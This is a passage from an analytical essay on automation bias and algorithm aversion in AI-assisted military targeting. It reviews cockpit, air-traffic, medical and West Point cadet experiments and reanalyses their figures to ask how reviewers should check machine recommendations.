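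The parallel with targeting is fairly close. An analyst who has spent years searching raw video for launchers has more basis for doubting a box that the software draws around a truck than a successor who has only ever confirmed or corrected boxes. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that habitual deference to software also removes the practice through which commanders develop what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Their argument is theoretical, and only measurements of skill can settle how much commanders lose. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites evidence that less experienced doctors changed their diagnoses more readily when software disagreed, so if relying on a machine deprives people of experience, it may also make them rely on it more.

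Another part of Bainbridge's argument applies less well to a reviewer with a queue of targets. She cited studies showing that people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, but this reviewer has plenty to look at. The reviewer faces a different problem, which Bainbridge also described. An organisation installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot redo the work in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She argued that if people must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. An armed force that did this would give up some of the speed it bought the software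 for.

### Why people might reject good advice

Bainbridge also described operators who used automation too little. At one plant, operators on the night shift turned off the automatic control and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there. She connected this with the importance of skill to people's status and to their confidence that they could take over. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

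A machine's mistakes seem to damage trust more than a person's do. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who shrugs off choosing a slow route but hesitates to use satellite navigation again after it chooses one. They found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when the algorithm had done better overall. Earlier writers they review suggested that people want perfect forecasts, think that only humans learn from experience, or doubt that a formula can account for the individual case. The last doubt is often sensible in war. An analyst may know that a farmer parks his tanker under the trees every Thursday, and the software may have no way to use that fact.

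Being responsible for deaths gives officers another reason to rely less on machines. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies, some of which covered military decisions. People disliked having machines make moral choices even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel. Decision support should weaken this objection because it leaves the choice to a person, but an officer who must answer for a strike may still want to rely on her own reasoning.

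The kind of task matters too. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies that found people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the task does not require individual treatment. By that rule, officers would welcome software that sorts satellite images and resist software that judges whether a particular man is a combatant. However, the analysis concerned preferences, and a tired officer may well rely on a tool she dislikes in principle.

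Theory allows for both too much and too little reliance on machines. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of recent economic experiments, concludes that people may underuse good AI, rely too much on deficient AI, and delegate responsibility strategically.

Part of the disagreement may depend on whether people see the machine's errors. Complacency should grow with repeated apparent successes, while aversion should follow a visible failure. Dietvorst and colleagues showed their participants the true result after each practice forecast, so participants could see the algorithm's errors. In a war, the staff may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a strike hit the wrong vehicle. The software then appears more reliable than it is, and little triggers aversion. This could help explain why experiments often find people rejecting good advice while accounts from wars describe people approving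 bad advice, but it is an inference from the theories, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the difference.

### The arithmetic of review

Complacency is easy to condemn, but under stable conditions it may do little harm. Suppose that reviewers receive 1,000 recommendations and always approve 95 per cent of the correct ones. The table gives three invented cases:

| Case | Machine's accuracy | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of all approvals |
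|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Mediocre machine, careful reviewers | 90% | 60% | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| (b) Good machine, lax reviewers | 98% | 20% | 931 | 16 | 1.7% |
| (c) The same machine with stale data, lax reviewers | 90% | 20% | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |

Suppose a machine makes 100 errors and the reviewers stop 60 of them, leaving 40 wrong approvals. If the machine instead makes 20 errors and the reviewers stop four, only 16 wrong approvals remain. A commander who looked only at the number of wrong approvals would conclude that review had improved, even though the reviewers had become a third as likely to catch any given error.

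Then the data go stale, perhaps because the enemy has moved or started using decoys. The machine's accuracy falls back to 90 per cent, but the reviewers keep the habits they formed when it was 98 per cent. Wrong approvals rise fivefold, to 80, twice as many as the careful reviewers let through at the same machine accuracy. Weaker checking can coincide with fewer errors until conditions change. A NASA talk on automation makes the same general point that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. With these lax reviewers, wrong approvals reach the 40 of case (a) when the machine's accuracy has fallen only to 95 per cent.

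The staff might not notice the change. In case (b) the reviewers reject 53 recommendations, of which 49 are correct and four are wrong. In case (c) they reject 65, of which 45 are correct and 20 are wrong. An officer who tracked the rejection rate would see it rise from 5.3 to 6.5 per cent, which looks like ordinary variation. To detect the problem, somebody would have to find out which of the approved targets were wrong.

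More careful checking takes time. If ten teams have 24 hours to review the 1,000 recommendations, and every team works without a break, each recommendation gets 14.4 minutes. If half the teams are resting at any moment, it gets 7.2. That may be enough time to study a photograph again, but not to wait hours for a drone to return to the spot. Teams working without a break could spend five minutes on each of 800 routine cases and 52 minutes on each of the other 200. But they first need to know which 200 are doubtful, and if they use the software's own confidence scores to choose, they will spend too little time on wrong recommendations that received high scores.

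### Why the reviewer needs other evidence

Extra time achieves little if the reviewer spends it on the same evidence that led to the machine's error. Suppose the software reports a launcher in a courtyard from a week-old satellite image. The reviewer opens the same image, sees a launcher and agrees. The software interpreted the image correctly, but the launcher left yesterday and a family's lorry is now parked there. The reviewer has checked the software's interpretation of the image without checking whether the target is still present.

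This greatly increases the number of errors that get through. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors in case (c) are misreadings of good images and 50 come from out-of-date images. Reviewers who look only at the machine's images and catch 80 per cent of the misreadings will stop 40 errors and miss 60. Even if they caught every misreading, they would still miss the other 50 errors, and more time or more reviewers would not help.

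An independent check uses separate evidence that could contradict the machine's conclusion, such as a new drone pass or a report from someone near the courtyard. Analysts have long had to avoid counting one source twice, and a machine's summary makes that harder when it leaves out where each item came from. The display can also bias the review. If the software shows only the reports that led it to call the truck a launcher, the reviewer won't see the intercepted call about drinking water.

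A second AI tool may not be independent either. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which systems with a common architecture fail to recognise the same things. Two tools built on the same language model could agree about the courtyard because they share a weakness, and a staff could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### Whether people alone would do worse

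None of this shows that a staff would make fewer mistakes without the machine. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though its computer had not given it faulty advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 per cent on average. Supporters of military AI also argue that such systems are typically more precise than people and do not feel the anger, frustration or desire for revenge that can lead to war crimes. An article from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, partly accepts this argument.

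This is a strong argument, and evidence of automation bias does not refute it. If an unaided staff picked wrong targets 15 per cent of the time, even the lax reviewers with stale data would do better, at 8.6 per cent. A force that abandoned the software because its reviewers were complacent would then hit more wrong targets for the same number of strikes.

However, the 15 per cent is invented, and the argument depends on the real figure. The average from the 136 studies cannot supply it, because an enemy tries to deceive the software, which patients and parolees do not usually do, and the true outcome of a strike may remain unknown. The software's freedom from anger is also only a partial advantage, since the person who approves the target may still be angry.

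The right comparison is between people working with the machine and similar people working without it, on the same cases, with the same time and raw information. The machine's accuracy alone is the wrong measure because reviewers can remove its errors but can also reject its good advice. The Air Force's third trial compared software with people, so it does not show whether people do better with the software than without it.

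The comparison also has to include the number of strikes, not just the error rate. If an unaided staff approves 100 targets and 10 per cent are wrong, it makes 10 mistakes. The staff in case (b) has a much lower error rate, 1.7 per cent, but approves 947 targets and makes 16 mistakes. Whether that is better depends on what the additional strikes achieved and what the force would have done instead. The comparison should also include missed launchers, since they may be used to kill people.

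A fair trial would assign cases at random to teams with and without the software, and score both groups of teams against facts they didn't know. It would also need to run long enough for the reviewers to get used to a reliable machine, and then let the data become outdated without telling them. A trial that stopped earlier would measure the 1.7 per cent in case (b) but not the 8.6 per cent in case (c).

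## Laboratory experiments on following machine advice

Laboratory experiments can provide much of the comparison between people working with and without a machine. Aviation psychologists began running them in the 1990s, and their work identified two kinds of error in automation bias, commission and omission.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full set-up and figures. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an aid in one corner of the screen,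 which announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

Across 100 events, the aid gave no instruction on six and a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an instruction (41 per cent), while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). Students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

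According to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) thought the result should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the aid was right on the other 88 events, and there it helped:

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
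| 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The middle row is the total minus the first row.) Students with the aid did better overall, but they often made mistakes that students without it rarely made. Whether the aid helps on balance depends on how often it fails. Students gained about 0.13 correct responses per event when the aid was right and lost about 0.52 per event when it failed. If they had kept relying on it to the same degree, the aid would have stopped improving their overall results once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation counts every event equally, but a commander might give up many correct routine responses to avoid one wrong strike.

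On average the students guessed that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so overrating it does not explain why they made mistakes by following it. This result does not fit well with the theory that people defer to software as they would to a senior expert. Shared responsibility fits better, because students who felt that the aid had taken over watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. However, they answered that question after the flights, and some may have been trying to explain what they had just done.

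### Airline pilots and a poor route

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) used a task closer to planning an operation than pressing buttons when a gauge turns red. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten sketched their own routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that kept within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

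In one of the four cases, the automatic suggestion was bad. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested routing a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio between two severe storms that might have merged. Of the ten pilots who were automatically given this route, four chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who sketched their own. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap as wide as four against one, in either direction, about 30 per cent of the time if the automatic suggestion had no effect.

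The pilots' reasoning is more informative than the count of their choices. Nine of the ten who received the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them produced the better, western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence towards the end. They then went back to the computer's route without examining the uncertain weather around that route. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore thought that "overreliance" was too shallow a label. These pilots had looked at alternatives, but they kept the computer's route when they found a fault in another. A military staff that develops an alternative to a machine's plan could make the same mistake.

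In another case, drawing a route by hand changed what pilots noticed. Those who had to choose each leg themselves zoomed in on a turning point, saw how close the next leg came to the storm, and mostly chose a route farther away. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 accepted one that passed closer to the storm, generally after looking at the national map. That route was reasonable, so nobody made a mistake. But the researchers admitted that they had not foreseen the question of forecast uncertainty in this case, and so had made much the same oversight as the pilots.

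The program also helped pilots in a third case. Four of the ten pilots working by hand flew south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots working by hand had not looked at the winds on the map. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes took the better route north.

### Simulated command tasks

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied the question in a simulated targeting task, in which 18 people paired enemy targets with friendly units that could engage them. An automated aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. One version only showed relevant information, such as distances. Three others gave advice, ranging from a ranked list of pairings to a single best choice. People decided faster with a reliable aid than by hand. When the 80 per cent aid was wrong, accuracy fell more with any of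 the three kinds of advice than with information alone, whereas errors by the 60 per cent aid reduced accuracy with both advice and information.

A likely reason is that people who receive only the distances still have to compare them and may notice that one looks odd, whereas people who receive a ranked list can skip the comparison. The result matters for option generators because their purpose is to rank options.

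Professionals are also vulnerable to imperfect automation. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance fell significantly with an imperfect one. It fell even though they seem to have noticed something was wrong with the aid, since they felt more confident of managing without it.

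Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied such findings to command and control in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, drawing mostly on other people's experiments. She argued that a computer-generated answer discourages people from looking for information that contradicts it, and that a shortage of time makes this worse. She concluded that high levels of automation suit rigid tasks with little chance of failure but are a bad fit for military command. The cockpit experiments provide good support for her first claim, but the claim about time has less support because later studies of time pressure have had conflicting results.

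### Why a better aid can produce more bias

People make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the experiments behind this finding. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, attribute it to trust, because users who perceive a system as highly reliable often stop examining its output critically.

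Some of this is learning. Users of an aid that works well in the morning and badly in the afternoon regularly see what a mistake looks like, while users of an aid that has been right 200 times in a row get no practice at catching one. Checking also finds fewer errors as the aid becomes more reliable. If each check takes two minutes and the aid is wrong one time in five, an operator who checks everything will find an error about every ten minutes. If the aid is wrong one time in a hundred, the operator will work for more than three hours per error found, and may reasonably wonder whether to use the time for something else.

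Calibrated reliance allows operators to check an aid somewhat less as it improves. This becomes a bias when they also stop checking cases where a mistake would be grave, or overlook contrary evidence already on the screen, as the students in Skitka's experiment did.

Letting through a larger share of errors need not mean more mistakes in total, as with the lax reviewers of a good machine in the earlier example, so the finding is no reason to buy worse software. But it does mean that officers' careful review of an unreliable prototype is weak evidence about how they will review the finished product.

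### What newer studies add

Researchers long associated over-reliance with multitasking, but Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks as well. These were typically diagnostic tasks in which the machine's answer was hard to check. An analyst deciding whether a blurred shape is a launcher faces the same kind of task. Lyell and Coiera also noted that few studies reported whether errors were significantly more common with the aid than in a control condition. Without that comparison, an experimenter cannot tell errors caused by the machine from those an analyst would have made anyway, such as mistaking a tanker for a launcher.

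*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which 120 people wrote simulated prescriptions, either with software that warned of dangerous ones or, as a control, without it. When the software failed to warn them, they made 24 to 33 per cent more omission errors than with no software. They acted on false warnings in more than half of cases. Correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors. Harder tasks and interruptions did not affect the bias, contrary to the theory that overload causes it. How much people checked seems to have mattered more. Fewer of them consulted the relevant drug references when the software was wrong than when they had no software, and those who spent less time checking made more errors.

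Experience helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

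| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists performed far worse when the advice was wrong. But the left-hand column shows their performance with correct advice, which was probably better than they would have managed alone, so each gap includes both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. Separating these effects would require a group that worked without advice.

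Language models add a new concern because their fluent prose can convey more confidence than the answer deserves. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in diagnosis, even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no study that had directly tested whether language models make this bias worse than older software did. A direct test would give some doctors a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and others the same diagnosis as a well-written argument.

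Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with nearly 20,000 participants. They concluded that expertise, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of verification all affect automation bias, along with the long-suspected factors of trust and attention. Their review is useful for finding conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect, but it is a poor guide to how common the effect is, because they included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance and excluded research on whether people accept AI at all. A review that selected studies of algorithm aversion in the same way would suggest that people tend to reject machine advice.

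### Tests of remedies

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies with 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Some learned only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. Others learned that they must check every instruction. A third group also heard about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

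Only the explanation of the two errors reduced commission errors. Students who had heard it made an average of 2.59 out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 among those who knew only that they could check. Students ordered to check everything averaged 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had any effect. Nothing reduced omission errors, perhaps because a forewarned person can doubt a wrong instruction but has nothing to doubt when the aid is silent. The second crew member had to do 75 multiplication problems as well as help monitor the flight, but reviewers in a headquarters also have other work to do.

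Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. In one later experiment, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this may only mean that conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Requiring a signature on a form would be unlikely to create that feeling.

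When the same pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An officer who must explain an approval might therefore sincerely report evidence that nobody saw. Requiring a reason is more likely to help if the officer has to write it before deciding and cite a particular image or report.

Evidence mentioned earlier suggests that people follow wrong advice less if they commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. The flight-planning experiment included an extreme version of this, in which pilots never saw a suggested route. These pilots mostly avoided the gap between the storms, but they also flew into the headwinds more often. Withholding advice seems to have reduced both wrong and correct reliance. Making pilots ask for the route had much less effect, with three of ten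 taking the bad one, compared with four of ten who got it automatically.

A milder change is to provide information instead of a recommendation, which worked in the targeting task when the aid was fairly reliable. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, summarised in Ethical Psychology (2026), lists this remedy along with moving the advice elsewhere on the screen and showing an updated confidence level. A confidence level can help only if it is lower when the advice is wrong, but software that correctly reads an out-of-date image may give wrong advice and still display 97 per cent.

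According to Romeo and Conti, explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users without improving their decisions, and explanations that are too technical or too simple may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff. They prefer designs that push people to verify the answer independently, since people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about wrong advice. *Check the box!*, a study of software that screens job applicants, likewise found that how thoroughly people verified affected the quality of their decisions, and concluded that remedies have to address the organisation as well as the software. However, other participants corrected fewer machine errors when a correction took extra work, so a design that makes checking laborious may lead people to check less.

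There is little evidence that offering several options works better than offering one. In the targeting task, wrong advice still hurt performance when the ranked list was longer, and ranking options still amounts to recommending the top one. The pilots who chose the bad route often had a better one on the screen. Several options might help more if the software presented them in no particular order and showed the main weakness of each, but this is a guess.

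*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the remedies tested so far "have produced little success". Many of the tests also count only errors on wrong advice, so a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Suppose a new screen layout prevents ten wrong approvals per thousand recommendations but makes officers reject 80 correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the 80 were, but a force that knew only the first number would adopt the layout anyway.

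### From the simulator to a headquarters

Unlike accounts of wars, these experiments establish cause and effect. People saw the same events with and without an aid, researchers knew the right answer, and errors changed when the aid was wrong. This happened to students, controllers and physicians using quite different machines, so officers are probably susceptible too.

The rates at which people accepted wrong advice in these experiments do not transfer directly to military systems, because they depend on how often people meet errors. Experimenters need enough wrong advice to measure anything, so the aid failed on 12 per cent of events in the first cockpit study and 30 per cent of the later mammograms. Applying the students' 65 per cent to a targeting system that errs in 2 per cent of cases would predict 13 wrong approvals per thousand recommendations. That figure is probably too low, because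 the accuracy finding implies that officers using the better system would accept a larger share of its errors than the students did.

Skitka's students also had gauges a few centimetres from the aid, and knew that the gauges were always right. An officer has no such gauge, and the contrary evidence may be in another building, classified above the officer's clearance, or planted by the enemy. If people overlook contrary evidence that they can see and trust, they are unlikely to do better when they have to go and find it.

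Higher stakes could make people either more or less likely to follow bad machine advice. An officer who might kill a family has a strong reason to check the advice, whereas students flying for course credit had little reason to care about a missed gauge. But real stakes also bring fatigue, a queue of other targets and a superior waiting for an answer. The pilots who took the bad route were experienced professionals who knew the danger of thunderstorms, although they also knew they were using a Macintosh and not flying an aircraft.

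Long-term use is the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory. The cockpit trials took little more than an hour in total, and the flight-planning session took three hours, half of it training. That is long enough to show that people follow bad advice almost at once, but far too short to show whether they lose the skill to recognise it or whether months of use teach them which kinds of advice to distrust. A student working alone in a cubicle also lacks the arguments, shift handovers and memories of embarrassing software mistakes that are part of working on a staff.

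## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and officers

Few experiments of this kind have used military participants, and the best known one takes its task from a survey of civilians. In that survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military identification task to about 9,000 adults in 2022, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024.

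### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, in which they had ten or seven seconds and could see the features less clearly.

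In most test rounds, the participant gave an answer, received advice from a "team member" (either an AI algorithm or a human analyst), and then kept or changed the answer. Half of the advisers had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training", while the other half were still in training. In about one round in nine, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with knowledge of the technology. People who know nothing about a technology tend to distrust it, people who know a little tend to overrate their understanding of it (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and people who know a lot have learned its limits. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI from a short quiz, questions about exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. The results fitted the expected pattern. When the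 advice came from an AI, participants with the least background changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent.

These differences are modest, since five percentage points amount to one extra changed answer in 20 rounds. The high end of the curve is also based on few people, as three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 index and nobody scored above 0.86.

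A bigger difficulty is that a changed answer may be an improvement. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so it contradicted participants about half the time, however good they were. Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers overall, so they switched in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them (assuming that hardly anyone abandoned an answer the adviser had just confirmed). For many of them this was reasonable, because the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking a second opinion. The curve therefore describes reliance on the advice, only part of which is automation bias.

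Some people in the study had done badly in practice and then changed an answer on the AI's advice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of these changes corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with a lot. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped these people decide when to follow the AI's advice, as well as how often.

A fully trained human adviser persuaded people most often, but when the adviser was still in training, people preferred the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public expects an unfinished algorithm to outperform a partly trained person. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how much a particular algorithm had been tested.

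### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. All were taking a compulsory international relations course, and about 45 per cent of those invited took part, in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course grade. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

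The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians did. They also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials:

| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Adviser was a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

(The summary tables in the same paper give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, without an explanation. The cadets come out lower either way.)

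Kahn and colleagues see the gap between 8.5 and 4.6 per cent as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets had nothing else to go on, so it was sensible to give more weight to an adviser with better credentials. But the researchers chose right or wrong advice at random for both kinds of adviser, so the "extensively tested" ones were right no more often than the trainees, and the cadets received no feedback during the test rounds that could have revealed this. They adjusted their trust to a description of the system. Officers who base their trust on a contractor's assurances would be doing the same thing, and how well calibrated their trust is would depend on whether the assurances are true.

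Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. The cadets' difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A cadet who defers to an algorithm's wrong advice may tend to defer to advice in general, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

### What the percentages count

In the study's headline result, cadets changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. This result covers only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

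Judging by the reported totals, both percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this error. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, 1,180 in all, and received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues report 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, and the reported total is 1,592. If the totals covered only rounds with wrong advice, they would be about half as large.

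The paper's regression analysis supports this reading. Kahn and colleagues explicitly limited it to easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. It uses 870 observations across both groups, compared with 2,108 for the headline figures. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. Dividing each group's raw error count (20 for cadets, 143 for civilians) by half that group's total gives almost the same rates, 7.8 and 18.0 per cent.

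The cadets still have an advantage after this correction, but both groups followed wrong advice about twice as often as the headline figures indicate. The cadets' figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The totals suggest otherwise:

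| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with correct advice (estimated as half) | 258 | 796 |
| Rounds counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| "Aversion" as a share of rounds with correct advice | 89% | 90% |

Both groups are recorded as turning down correct advice nine times out of ten, but that count most likely includes everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right, and many of these people had probably already given the same answer as the AI. A cadet who answers "enemy" and keeps that answer after the AI gives the same one has not rejected any advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

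The difference could reverse one of the study's conclusions. During practice, cadets got 77 per cent of pictures right and civilians 52 per cent. If they were as accurate in these rounds, the AI would have corrected a cadet's mistake in about 59 of the 258 rounds, and cadets accepted 29 of those corrections, or about half. It would have corrected a civilian's mistake in about 382 of the 796 rounds, and civilians accepted 78, or about a fifth. On these assumptions, cadets were much more willing than civilians to accept good advice, whereas the published figures show no difference. Time pressure probably made everyone less accurate than in practice, so these numbers are rough. But the published comparison cannot show that soldiers reject good advice more than they accept bad advice.

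The comparison of advisers is a better test of algorithm aversion because only the source of the advice differed. Cadets and civilians changed their answers slightly more often when the advice came from the AI than when it came from the human analyst, so there is no sign of algorithm aversion in this study.

The count of automation bias also omits cases in which a cadet and the AI made the same mistake, such as identifying a friendly aircraft as an enemy. The cadet then had no reason to change the answer, so the study recorded no bias. In a headquarters, however, an officer may stop looking for further evidence when the machine makes the same error as the officer.

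### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI protected the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets had more background in AI, with an average score of 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the civilians. They were also more sceptical of its accuracy. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

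Yet in the regression, only membership of the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice. Background in AI, trust in AI and the practice score did not. The survey's questions about AI did not capture what protected the cadets, which may have been their military training, the academy's selection of students, or effort. The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent, on a question with two possible answers, suggests that many of them never mastered the task or did not try very hard.

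The groups also answered three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because recognising a wing shape does not depend on technology and the average person's knowledge of AI has not changed much. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker for students under 25, many of whom spent those three years using chatbots and seeing them make mistakes. A civilian student surveyed in 2025 might have been as wary as the cadets. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. American civilian students surveyed in the same month as the cadets would have made a much better comparison.

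Two features of the task probably kept errors down in both groups. First, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which other research suggests reduces over-reliance. An analyst using Maven typically sees the yellow box and the object inside it at the same moment. Second, the task showed participants every aircraft, so nobody could miss one because the software had failed to flag it. When participants received no advice, they could not revise their answers, so the study could not measure omission errors.

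### Trainee gunners and labelled video

Australian researchers tested an aid that labels what is on a screen, which is closer to what computer-vision software does for an analyst. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner operating a remote weapon from 500 metres away to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared in each of 12 clips, which lasted about 20 seconds each. The rules allowed the gunner to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

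In half of the clips the stranger produced either a rifle or a camera, and in the other half either a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The first 54 trainees saw clear video and the labels made no difference to them. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too easy, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees:

| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
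|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video (54 trainees) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video (27 trainees) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these figures to the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average out to the totals for all the clips.)

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. Trainees who saw blurred video did best when the label was wrong, almost certainly by chance. An earlier pilot study by the same team had suggested that labels have some influence, so the lack of a significant effect surprised them.

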